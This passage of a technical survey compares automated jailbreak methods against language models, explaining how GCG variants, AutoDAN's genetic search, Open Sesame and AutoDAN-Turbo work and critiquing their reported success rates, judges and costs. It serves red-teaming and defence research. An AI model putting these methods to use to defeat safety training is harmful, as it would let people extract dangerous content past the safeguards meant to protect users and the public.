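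Surprisingly, the shared suffix did better on Llama-2-7B-Chat than suffixes made for individual requests, which worked only 56% of the time. One possible reason is that the universal search uses much more computation per suffix, since it tests each candidate on up to 25 requests. Another is that a search on a single request can sometimes find a trick that produces the right opening but no harmful answer, and such tricks may be less likely to work on many requests at once.

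Ben-Tov and Sharif also compared suffixes optimised for one request with suffixes optimised for ten, testing both on Gemma 3 12B with 100 new requests. Optimising for ten made most versions of the attack more universal.

### How much later versions improve on GCG

Researchers have published dozens of variants of GCG, and nearly every paper reports an improvement. The papers use different models, requests, judges and amounts of compute, so their figures are hard to compare. The most useful evidence comes from studies that test many methods under the same conditions.

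Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison is the best of these for jailbreaks, and it shows that GCG was still close to the best methods of its kind three years after its publication. The highest-ranked methods were two close relatives of GCG, PAL and MAC, with average ranks of about 3 and 3.5. GCG's average rank was about 4.5, and only PAL was significantly better. The ranking was based on loss, which doesn't always reflect success, but the methods that reached a lower loss also tended to get more harmful answers (a rank correlation of 0.90). The order was much the same on a different task, making planted documents appear in search results.

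*Claudini* compared 33 published methods, and its results suggest that some of the reported gains over GCG come from using a badly tuned version of it as the baseline. With its original settings, GCG reached an average loss of 4.43, while the best published method reached 3.23. An automatic search for better settings lowered GCG's loss to 3.26. The newer methods also improved with tuning, and the best of them reached 2.51, so some of their advantage is real.

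The same study had AI agents design new search methods, and the best two reached an average loss of 1.85. On Llama-2-7B, however, their losses were 4.17 and 4.49, slightly worse than the 4.15 of unmodified GCG, although the agents had used that model while developing their methods.

*Claudini* ranks methods by how well they force a model to output random tokens, which is a fair test of search but a poor test of jailbreaking, and it warns against treating the results as a ranking of jailbreaks. DeGCG, which had beaten GCG on jailbreaks by starting with the first target token, did worse than GCG here, with an average loss of 5.33, probably because a random string has no equivalent of "Sure". The version of GCG that optimises judged harmfulness came near the bottom, because the test had no harmful answers for a judge to rate.

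#### Exponentiated gradient descent

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, returned to the idea of optimising probabilities over the vocabulary, where GBDA had failed. Their method, exponentiated gradient descent, did better than GCG on all five models they tried, with 200 requests per model:

| Model attacked | GCG | Exponentiated gradient descent |
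|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.5% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 25.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.5% | 60.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| MPT-7B | 43.0% | 45.5% |

The difference is clearest on Mistral. On MPT it is only five requests out of 200, which could easily be chance. The new method was also much faster because it doesn't test hundreds of candidates at each step. So continuous methods can work, although this one beat GCG by a much smaller margin than GCG had beaten GBDA.

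GCG's figures in this table are very low. Zou and colleagues reported 99% for suffixes made for single requests on an earlier version of Vicuna, while Biswas and colleagues reported 25.5%. Much of the gap probably comes from how they counted successes. Zou and colleagues accepted any reasonable attempt to comply. Biswas and colleagues required two judge models to agree that an answer was harmful and one of them to give it a high score. They also used three sets of requests besides AdvBench. ASRs from different papers are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

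Biswas and colleagues also optimised universal suffixes, each on 50 requests. These succeeded 12.5% of the time on Llama-2 and 52.0% on Mistral. But the researchers tested each suffix on the same 50 requests used to make it, so the results don't show whether it would work on new ones.

#### Placing the tokens before the request

GCG doesn't have to produce a suffix. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran the same search with the optimised tokens in front of the request. They used 100 requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4 judge the answers:

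| Model attacked | Tokens after the request | Tokens before the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 71% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 91% | 83% |

The better position for the adversarial tokens depends on the model. Putting them before the request made the attack work better on Qwen2.5 but much worse on Mistral, so the usual practice of testing only suffixes would have made Qwen2.5 look safer than it was.

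Eddoubi and colleagues then moved the finished tokens to the other end of the request and counted an attack as successful if it worked in either position. For tokens optimised to go first, success on Vicuna rose from 83% to 99%. Some of that increase comes from having a second attempt, but the tokens did sometimes work in a position GCG had not optimised them for. On the other models the gain was at most 9 percentage points, and usually only 1.

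#### Changes to the rest of the prompt

Some of the largest reported improvements come from changing the target text or the starting suffix rather than the search itself. Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised suffixes for one request on Gemma 3 12B, changing one part of the attack at a time, and measured success on 100 new requests. Changing the loss brought no consistent gain. Replacing the standard affirmative opening with words from a version of the model that no longer refused raised the median score by more than half. This fits the earlier finding in *AdvPrefix* that "Sure, here is" is often a poor target. Starting the search from a handwritten jailbreak more than doubled the median score, but made the results vary much more from run to run.

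The highest scores came from putting the suffix inside a long handwritten template from earlier work. To measure the suffix's contribution, Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced it with 20 exclamation marks, which scored 2% on their own and 72% inside the template. In the single-request setting, an optimised suffix added at most about 6 percentage points to that, so most of the final score was due to the template rather than the search.

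Xiao and colleagues' method, BOSS, explores more widely than GCG. It raised the ASR of a universal suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7% and cut the time needed to find the suffix from 471 minutes to 195. But their test prompts put the optimised tokens before the request and ended with a fixed instruction telling the model how to begin its answer. That instruction is a weak jailbreak by itself, so both percentages may overstate the effect of the optimised tokens alone. The improvement over GCG is more reliable, since the prompts for both methods had the same format.

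Xiao and colleagues also tried a different source model, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, on which BOSS raised the attack success rate from 70.5% to 81.0%. According to a note under those results, the standard deviations are placeholders still to be filled in, so we can't tell how much the figures varied between runs.

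## AutoDAN: evolving a readable prefix with a genetic algorithm

AutoDAN starts from a jailbreak written by a person, rather than GCG's row of exclamation marks, and searches for a wording that works better. Liu and colleagues wanted the prefix to read like ordinary prose because simple filters can catch gibberish. They automated the search because people can't keep rewriting jailbreaks by hand every time a model changes. They argued that gradients are a poor guide for choosing words in readable text, so they used a genetic algorithm, which needs only a score for each candidate. AutoDAN runs a separate search for every harmful request, so each request gets its own prefix.

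### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm is a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a score, called its fitness. To make the next generation, it picks parents, favouring those with high fitness, and combines parts of them (crossover). It also makes occasional random changes (mutation). Many versions copy the best few candidates into the next generation unchanged (elitism). The cycle repeats until a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

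The population has to be varied, because crossover can only rearrange existing text. AutoDAN swaps whole sentences between paragraphs, since swapping random words would mostly produce nonsense.

### One generation of AutoDAN

The search begins with one handwritten jailbreak from the DAN series. AutoDAN has a language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) revise this text without changing its length, and the revisions form the population. They should stay close to the original, which has already worked in some situations, but differ enough from each other to give the search variety. A later comparison in *CRaFT* (2026) used a population of 16.

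AutoDAN then places each prompt before the harmful request and computes the loss. A prompt's fitness is the negative of its loss, $S=-\mathcal{L}$, so the highest possible fitness is zero. The top 10% of the population go straight into the next generation, so the best score can't get worse during this step, as it can during a step of GCG.

To fill the remaining places, AutoDAN draws parents at random with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. The chance of drawing prompt $J_i$ is

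$$P_{J_i}=\frac{e^{S_{J_i}}}{\sum_{j}e^{S_{J_j}}}$$

With three prompts in the draw, the calculation looks like this:

| Prompt | Fitness $S$ | $e^{S}$ | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.368 | 57% |
| B | −1.5 | 0.223 | 35% |
| C | −3.0 | 0.050 | 8% |

The three values of $e^S$ add up to 0.641, and AutoDAN selects each prompt with a probability equal to its share of that total. Fitness is the logarithm of the probability of the affirmative opening, so $e^S$ is the probability itself, which is 37% for prompt A, 22% for B and 5% for C.

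Only the differences between scores affect selection. If all three prompts scored 20 points lower, their chances would be the same, so selection can still work on a model where every prompt scores badly. Large differences cause a problem, because a prompt that scores 5 points higher than another is 148 times as likely to become a parent, and its descendants can soon make up most of the population.

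Each parent has a 50% chance of crossover with another parent. AutoDAN splits both prompts into sentences, picks up to five breakpoints at random, and flips a coin for each stretch of text to decide which child gets which parent's version. Suppose the parents have six sentences each, A1 to A6 and B1 to B6, with breakpoints after the second and fourth. The children might be A1 A2 B3 B4 A5 A6 and B1 B2 A3 A4 B5 B6. Both parents descend from the same handwritten text, so their third sentences, for example, probably serve similar purposes, which should help the children stay readable.

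Finally, each child has a 1% chance of mutation, in which the language model rewords it again. With a population of 16, this happens about once every seven generations.

### The search over words

Liu and colleagues call the algorithm described so far AutoDAN-GA. Their main method, AutoDAN-HGA (for "hierarchical genetic algorithm"), adds a second search over the words within sentences.

AutoDAN-HGA gives every word a score, ignoring proper nouns and very common words. The score starts as the average fitness of the prompts that contain the word. If the word already has a score from the previous round, the algorithm averages the old score with the new one:

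$$\text{score}_{\text{new}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{score}_{\text{old}}+\text{average fitness now}\big)$$

Suppose prompts A and B in the earlier table contain the word "reply", while C has "respond" instead. The average fitness for "reply" is −1.25, and averaging this with an old score of −1.75 gives a new score of −1.5. For "respond", a fitness of −3.0 and an old score of −2.0 give a new score of −2.5. The algorithm keeps a list of the highest-scoring words and uses them to replace near-synonyms in other prompts, so "reply" may replace "respond" in C. Each replacement is partly random.

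This is a crude way to judge a word. "Reply" gets a high score for appearing in two good prompts even if it had nothing to do with their success. Averaging with the old score limits the effect of one lucky round, so a word has to keep appearing in good prompts to keep a high score.

AutoDAN-HGA does five rounds of word replacement for every round of sentence swapping. (Liu and colleagues call these the sentence level and the paragraph level, after the unit being changed.) In the run they plotted, AutoDAN-GA's loss soon stopped falling, while AutoDAN-HGA's continued to fall. They concluded that AutoDAN-GA was stuck in a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss.

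The way the algorithm works makes this plausible. Crossover only swaps existing sentences, so if selection has left every prompt with the same third sentence, crossover can't change it. In AutoDAN-GA, only a mutation can, and mutations are rare. Each one also rewords a whole prompt at once, which may spoil the parts that were working. Word replacement makes small, frequent changes inside sentences, so it can improve a third sentence that all the prompts share. The word list also carries over from round to round, so a high-scoring word can come back after it has disappeared from the population.

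### When the search stops

AutoDAN stops after 100 iterations, or earlier if the start of the target model's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It then returns the prompt with the highest fitness.

The check for refusals saves time, but off-topic and nonsensical replies can also pass it because they contain no refusal. Liu and colleagues also used a list of refusal phrases as their main measure of success, so the search tends to stop just when that measure would count a success. They therefore had GPT-4 judge the answers as well. On a sample of 50 answers that GCG had obtained from Llama-2, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of five human judges 90% of the time, and the phrase list agreed 76% of the time. But GPT-4 overcounted successes, at 24% of the answers compared with the human judges' 14%. The phrase list also counted 14%, because its errors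 in both directions cancelled out.

### How much comes from the human-written start

To find out which parts of AutoDAN matter, Liu and colleagues started with a bare version and added one part at a time. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with the 520 requests from AdvBench:

| Version | ASR by phrase list | ASR by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreak with no search | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Bare genetic algorithm | 27.3% | 28.1% |
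| + handwritten jailbreak as the start | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| + rewording by a language model | 56.2% | 58.5% |
| + search over words | 60.8% | 65.6% |

The handwritten jailbreak alone almost never worked against Llama-2. The genetic algorithm without it did far better, so most of the final success rate comes from the search. Starting from the handwritten jailbreak still added 14 percentage points.

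That figure probably understates how much AutoDAN depends on human writing. The bare version started from a simple handwritten jailbreak rather than random text. This was a passage of similar length that told the model to act as an assistant that answers every question. The experiment therefore compares a sophisticated human-written start with a plain one, and doesn't test how the algorithm would do without any human-written text to start from.

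How much the search adds to a handwritten prompt also depends on the model and the prompt. The handwritten template that Ben-Tov and Sharif used on Gemma 3 accounted for most of the attack's success, whereas the DAN prompt had almost no effect on Llama-2 until the search had changed it.

Rewording by a language model added 15 points compared with the simpler versions, which replaced words with synonyms. The benefit seems to come largely from a better starting population. In a separate test with 100 requests, Liu and colleagues changed only how AutoDAN-GA created that population. The ASR was 51% when a language model reworded the handwritten jailbreak, and 33% when a program replaced about a tenth of the words with synonyms from a dictionary. The model's versions were often more fluent and made more sense in context.

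The evidence for the word-level search is weaker. It added 4.6 points when success was measured with the phrase list, which is 24 requests out of 520 and could be chance. The gain was 7 points when GPT-4 judged the responses. On Vicuna and Guanaco, where AutoDAN-GA already succeeded about 95% of the time, the GPT-4-judged success rate was 3 points and 1 point lower, respectively, with the word-level search. Escaping a plateau may matter only on models that are hard to jailbreak.

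Liu and colleagues added the parts in only one order, so the gains can't be attributed to each part alone. Rewording might have added more or less than 15 points if it hadn't started from the DAN prompt. Later researchers have generally kept starting from human-written prompts. *CRaFT* used a newer model for the rewording but took its initial population from the original AutoDAN collection.

### What AutoDAN needs, and where it fails

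AutoDAN doesn't use gradients, but it needs the probability that the target model gives to each token of the affirmative opening. An attacker therefore normally needs a copy of the model, as with GCG. *CRaFT* calls this "gray-box" access, between white-box and black-box.

Liu and colleagues ran their Llama-2 experiments without a system prompt. When they gave the model a robust one, the genetic algorithm performed poorly. They compared the problem to vanishing gradients, where the training signal in a neural network becomes too weak to learn from. Something similar could happen here if every prompt in the population leaves the model almost certain to refuse, because the small differences in fitness would then be a poor guide to which prompt is closest to working.

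Results on HarmBench suggest that the weakness is serious. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists an ASR of 0.5% for the original AutoDAN on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 0.8% for simply asking the harmful question. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN reached 66.0%, compared with 24.3% for simply asking. The requests and the judge were different too, so a system prompt may not explain the whole drop from 60.8% to 0.5%. Still, AutoDAN's success on Llama-2 clearly depends heavily on the test conditions.

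### Other methods with similar names or designs

Several other attacks are easy to confuse with AutoDAN. *AutoDAN: Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method with the same name, which uses gradients. *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm but evolves gibberish. Some of the people who made the original AutoDAN also made AutoDAN-Turbo, which has no genetic algorithm.

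| Method | What it searches over | What the attacker needs from the target model |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (Liu) | Rewordings of a handwritten prefix | Probabilities of the opening's tokens |
| AutoDAN (Zhu) | A readable suffix, one token at a time | Gradients and probabilities |
| Open Sesame | A universal suffix of arbitrary tokens | Text of the replies |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Jailbreak strategies described in words | Text of the replies |

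*ForgeDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the first two AutoDAN-HGA and AutoDAN-STO (for "single token optimisation") to tell them apart. But it wrongly describes AutoDAN-HGA as a black-box method that scores prompts by how many words they have in common. AutoDAN-HGA's score is the negative loss, which can't be computed from the text of the replies alone.

#### Zhu's AutoDAN

The method by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues writes a suffix from left to right, as a language model writes text. For each new token, it shortlists candidates using the gradient and the ordinary probability of each token, then tests them, much as GCG does. In the test, a candidate $x$ gets the score

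$$w\log p(\text{opening}\mid\text{prompt},x)+\log p(x\mid\text{prompt})$$

The first term rewards tokens that make the affirmative opening likely, and the second rewards tokens that read naturally after the text so far. The weight $w$, usually 100, sets the balance between them.

Because the two terms are added, their relative influence depends on the context. Many words read naturally after "by", so their scores on the second term are close and the first term determines the choice. After "by inject", almost the only natural continuation is "ing", so the second term determines the choice. GCG can't easily produce readable text this way because it changes tokens in the middle of a finished string, and changing an early word can disrupt the meaning of everything after it.

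On Vicuna-7B, a suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 88.0% of 25 new ones, and it still worked when a filter blocked text that looked like gibberish. The search had no handwritten jailbreak to copy, yet some of its suffixes resembled human ones, such as setting the request in a fictional world, asking for the answer in another language, or giving detailed instructions about format. This shows that an automated search can find at least some of the tricks that people discovered without copying them. It is also evidence that gradients can guide a search over readable text.

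Llama-2 was harder to jailbreak. With the usual weight, suffixes optimised on a single request worked on 11.3% of new requests. Raising the weight to 150 increased this to 35.0% but made the suffixes less readable. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that genetic methods had jailbroken Llama-2 more often while keeping the text readable, but pointed out that those methods need handwritten jailbreaks to start from, which may limit the variety of what they find.

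#### Open Sesame

Lapid and colleagues used neither gradients nor a handwritten starting prompt. Their population consists of random strings of 20, 40 or 60 tokens, and crossover and mutation work on individual tokens. They add each suffix to 50 randomly chosen requests and collect the replies. A separate model converts each reply and its target opening into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, and the suffix's score is the average similarity between the replies and their targets. A run of 100 generations takes between 50,000 and 150,000 queries, depending on population size.

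On AdvBench requests that the search hadn't used, the suffixes had an average ASR of about 95% on Vicuna-7B and 98% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. These figures are higher than GCG's but don't measure the same thing. The researchers told the models to begin with "Sure, here is a" if they knew the answer and with "No, I don't" otherwise. With that instruction and no suffix, the success rate was already 16.3% on Llama-2, but only 0.6% on Vicuna. An answer counted as a success if it began with the required words and contained no refusal phrase, whatever else it contained. One published success, in reply to a request about poisoning a water supply, ends up giving advice on spraying garden pests with a common biological insecticide. The experiment shows that a genetic algorithm can find a universal suffix using only the models' replies, but it doesn't show that 98% of the answers were harmful.

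#### AutoDAN-Turbo

AutoDAN-Turbo searches for jailbreak strategies rather than exact wordings. One language model writes a jailbreak, the target replies, and another model scores how harmful the reply is. When one attempt scores higher than another, a separate model compares the two prompts and writes a short description of the strategy that seems to explain the improvement. AutoDAN-Turbo stores this description in a library, along with the reply to the weaker prompt. When the target later gives a similar reply, AutoDAN-Turbo looks up the strategies that produced the biggest improvements and has the attacking model use them in its next attempt.

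Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN-Turbo on HarmBench, where it succeeded 88.5% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of late 2023. It averaged 57.7% across eight models, compared with 33.1% for the next-best black-box method, Rainbow Teaming, which relies on strategies written by people. Success varied widely between developers' models, and a version with a weaker attacking model succeeded only 1.6% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2.1.

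AutoDAN-Turbo had built its library partly by attacking the same HarmBench requests, which might have inflated its scores. But on requests from other collections, its ASR fell by less than 4%. The library didn't need human examples to get started, although the attacking model's pretraining data may well have included text about jailbreaks. Adding seven human-designed strategies from published papers raised the ASR on GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to 93.4%.

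More recent models are a better test. Liu and Xiao (2025), in *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, reported that AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 68.9% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B and 21.2% on OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They then had it try many combinations of strategies at each turn and keep the best, which raised the success rates to 84.5% and 33.7%. Keeping the best of eight prompts generated from the same strategies worked nearly as well on Llama (82.0%), but reached only 26.1% on o4-mini.

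## Success and cost on the model being attacked

When the source and target are the same model, GCG and AutoDAN succeed about equally often if the model has weak safety training. On Llama-2, which is harder to jailbreak, studies disagree about which attack is better. Liu and colleagues ran both on the 520 AdvBench requests, with a separate search for each request and up to 1,000 steps for GCG. They gave Llama-2 no system prompt. The table shows the ASR according to their list of refusal phrases and according to GPT-4:

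| Model attacked | GCG, phrase list | AutoDAN-HGA, phrase list | GCG, GPT-4 | AutoDAN-HGA, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 97.1% | 97.7% | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Guanaco-7B | 98.1% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 93.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.4% | 60.8% | 43.1% | 65.6% |

AutoDAN has a clear lead only on Llama-2. On Guanaco, the two judges disagree about which attack did better.

Liu and colleagues also took the text made for each request and tried it on the next 20 requests in the list. These are the results by phrase list:

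| Text reused | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten DAN prompt | 34.2% | 36.2% | 2.3% |
| GCG suffix | 30.6% | 35.4% | 12.9% |
| AutoDAN-HGA prefix | 81.0% | 79.4% | 28.1% |

The AutoDAN paper suggests that readable text is less likely to overfit to one request. The handwritten prompt AutoDAN starts from may account for some of its advantage on Vicuna and Guanaco, where that prompt alone works about a third of the time. It can't account for much of the advantage on Llama-2, where the prompt alone almost never works.

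This test puts GCG at a disadvantage, because an attacker who wanted one suffix for many requests would optimise it on many requests. Suffixes made that way worked on most new requests in the original GCG experiments. But AdvBench makes reusing a suffix look easier than it is, because many of the "new" requests are close to old ones. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench after merging requests for the same thing.

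### Running time

On a single Nvidia A100, GCG averaged 922 seconds per request and AutoDAN-HGA averaged 715. At those rates, all 520 requests would take about 133 hours with GCG and 103 with AutoDAN-HGA. Both programs stop early when the reply contains no refusal phrase, so an attack that succeeds more often also tends to finish sooner. The bare version of AutoDAN, which succeeded less than half as often as AutoDAN-HGA on Llama-2, took 838 seconds. Some of AutoDAN-HGA's speed advantage in this experiment therefore comes from its higher success rate.

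Mazeika and colleagues give a similar figure for GCG, about 20 minutes per suffix on a 7B model with the same type of GPU. *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (2024) counted attempts instead of seconds. AutoDAN succeeded in 56 of 4,022 attempts, or one in 72, while GCG succeeded in 54 of 12,262, or one in 227. An attempt doesn't take the same amount of computation in both methods, though, and neither measure includes the work people put into writing the DAN prompts.

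These gaps are small compared with those between other attacks. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that the computation jailbreaks need can vary by orders of magnitude, so success rates at a fixed number of queries may not reflect how much effort an attack takes. For GCG and AutoDAN, reuse affects the total computation more than the difference in speed does, because an attacker can search once for a universal suffix and then paste it after any number of requests.

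### Whether the ranking holds elsewhere

HarmBench is the largest comparison that includes both attacks. It has 400 text requests, of which 200 are ordinary harmful requests, 100 come with background material, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Mazeika and colleagues had every model write up to 512 tokens and used the same trained judge throughout, with a separate check for copyrighted text. These are some of the results:

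| Model attacked | GCG, one suffix per request | GCG, one suffix for many requests | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32.5% | 21.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 30.0% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 37.5% | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 59.2% | 52.5% | 47.3% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 61.5% | 40.7% | 53.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5% | 61.5% | 66.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 67.0% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
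| Orca 2 7B | 46.0% | 38.7% | 71.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5% | 62.5% | 75.0% |

The requests for copyrighted text almost always failed, so the practical maximum success rate is about 75%. On the 200 ordinary requests, GCG and AutoDAN each succeeded about 90% of the time against Vicuna 7B.

The researchers ran both attacks on 18 open models, not counting one they had specially hardened. GCG had an average success rate of 57% and AutoDAN 54%, and each did better on nine of the models. Most of the models where AutoDAN did better had little or no safety training. One of these, Zephyr, complied with 83% of the ordinary harmful requests when asked directly. AutoDAN did worst on Llama 2, where it worked no better than asking directly.

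A universal GCG suffix succeeded less often than separate suffixes on 17 of the 18 models, whereas in the original GCG experiments on Llama 2 the universal suffix did much better. Mazeika and colleagues also optimised one suffix on four models at once, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. On each model, its success rate was at most about 6 percentage points below that of a universal suffix optimised for that model alone, and on Llama 2 13B it was 5 points higher.

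HarmBench isn't fully independent of GCG, because GCG's lead author, Andy Zou, also co-wrote HarmBench. To save money, HarmBench also replaced the commercial models that some attacks rely on with the open model Mixtral. This may have weakened AutoDAN, which originally used GPT-4 to reword its prompts.

Other comparisons don't settle which attack succeeds more often. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a toolkit that includes both attacks and tested them on AdvBench. AutoDAN had a higher success rate than GCG on every model, averaging 88% on the eight open models, compared with 57% for GCG. The gap was much smaller on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where AutoDAN succeeded 51% of the time and GCG 46%.

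*A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* used 60 questions and found, as HarmBench did, that the more successful attack depended on the target model. GCG succeeded on 17 questions and AutoDAN on 8 against Llama, while AutoDAN succeeded on 42 and GCG on 33 against Vicuna. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024), GCG succeeded more often than AutoDAN on all five models tested, with the gap ranging from 99.6% against 99.4% to 57.1% against 1.9%.

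Across these studies, AutoDAN's ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat ranges from 0.5% to 66%. When GCG makes a separate suffix for each request, its ASR stays between about 30% and 60%, including in the original GCG paper. GCG is therefore the more dependable attack on a model that refuses firmly. Some of the disagreement probably arises because AutoDAN performs poorly when Llama-2 has a robust system prompt, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* suggests another reason. GCG's loss fell smoothly during the search, but AutoDAN's fluctuated, and AutoDAN's success seemed to depend heavily on random search. Such an attack can do very well when many wordings work but fail almost completely when few do.

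### How the judge changes the result

Some of the disagreement comes from how success is judged. In Liu and colleagues' check of 50 answers, the phrase list and the human judges each counted seven successes, but they agreed on only 76% of the answers, which implies that they had just one success in common. The phrase list can miss a success when the model answers fully and then adds "However, this is illegal". GPT-4's judgments matched the human ones on 90% of the answers. It counted all seven of the human judges' successes, but also counted five of their failures as successes.

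The ASR also depends heavily on which model judges the answers. For the same 50 answers, it was 22% with Vicuna-33B as the judge, 34% with Llama-2-13B and 74% with GPT-3.5, compared with 14% with human judges. The GPT-3.5 figure may be inflated because the researchers counted an answer as a success whenever it triggered OpenAI's content filter.

Zhou and colleagues tested judges on a larger sample of 400 answers that people had labelled:

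| Judge | Correct overall | Failures wrongly counted as successes | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase rules | 66.8% | 40.2% | 1 second |
| Llama Guard, a safety model | 79.8% | 5.4% | 3.5 minutes |
| Small trained classifier | 90.5% | 3.9% | 15 seconds |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.5% | 7.4% | 12 minutes |

Mazeika and colleagues found that the ASR measured with a phrase list could change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the model generated before the list was applied. Papers had used different lengths, so their figures weren't comparable even for the same attack and model. The researchers also gave several judges random harmless paragraphs as if they were answers to harmful requests. The AdvBench phrase list correctly rejected only 28% of the paragraphs, while HarmBench's own judge rejected 98%.

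Even an accurate judge may have a low standard for success. HarmBench's judge counts a clear attempt to comply as a success, so a keylogger that doesn't run can still count. This is deliberate, because the benchmark is meant to measure a model's safeguards separately from its abilities. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) instead introduced a judge that scores how much useful information an answer gives. The paper found that existing judges greatly overstated success compared with human ratings, and explained this partly by the tendency of jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training to make it less capable.

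### Whether the answers are any good

It is hard to check whether a bomb recipe is correct, and there is usually no unrestricted version of the same model to compare it with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse biology or maths questions, either through the system prompt or through fine-tuning, and then jailbroke them. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

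$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The second accuracy covers only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect it. The 70B model originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. If only 47% of its answers under a jailbreak were right, for example, the tax would be about 50%.

The team tested eight attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, had the highest tax, at up to 92%. On the school maths problems, PAIR and a related method called TAP had the highest taxes. GCG succeeded about as often as TAP on those problems but had a much lower tax, so its answers must have been much more accurate.

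This may be because GCG leaves the request's wording alone, whereas PAIR and TAP change a lot around it. AutoDAN also keeps the original request, but it adds long instructions that could distract the model. In general, an attack's success rate didn't predict its tax.

Safety training itself doesn't seem to cause the loss. When the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt that cancelled the ban, the model answered as accurately as before. The loss wasn't smaller for larger models, and it wasn't consistently larger on harder maths problems. The experiment uses maths and multiple-choice biology as stand-ins, so the loss on real harmful instructions could be different.

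A correct answer may also add little if it is easy to find elsewhere. One of the HarmBench researchers searched Google and found answers to half of 20 AdvBench requests, but to none of 20 HarmBench requests that came with background material. Requests with background material were also easier to jailbreak. On Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 58.0% of them, compared with 34.5% of ordinary requests.

### Larger and newer models

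Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, reported that GCG works less well on larger models. They ran it ten times per prompt on AdvBench requests and on a set of harmful coding requests:

| Model attacked | AdvBench, phrase list | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
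| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0% | 12.3% |

The phrase list was useless on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, because the model rarely used the listed phrases in its reasoning. Tan and colleagues think the coding requests were easier because models have more trouble recognising harmful intent in code.

They attribute the falling success rate to size, arguing that larger models have a more complicated loss for GCG to search. But the three models come from different companies and were trained differently, and only GPT-OSS-20B reasons before answering, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size. The search also tested only 20,000 candidates (100 per step for 200 steps), about 8% as many as the original GCG. A full search might raise the success rate above 4%.

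Comparisons within model families suggest that size has little effect on robustness. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between the two in six families with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. GCG did slightly better on the largest Llama 2 than on the smallest. Zhou and colleagues found that the 13B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna were slightly easier to jailbreak than the 7B versions, on average across eleven attacks. Differences between families were much larger, so how a company trains its model probably matters more than the model's size.

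### Models hardened against attack

Training a model on a fixed collection of attacks does little to protect it from new ones. When Liu and colleagues tried this on Vicuna with 100 requests, GCG's attack success rate fell only from 97% to 94%, and AutoDAN's from 97% to 93%. This is probably because both attacks search again on the trained model and find new prompts that work.

Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, keeps attacking the model while it trains. It maintains a pool of 180 GCG suffixes with their requests. In each round, it picks eight, improves them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model. If $p$ is the probability of the affirmative opening, one part of the training loss is

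$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log(1-p)$$

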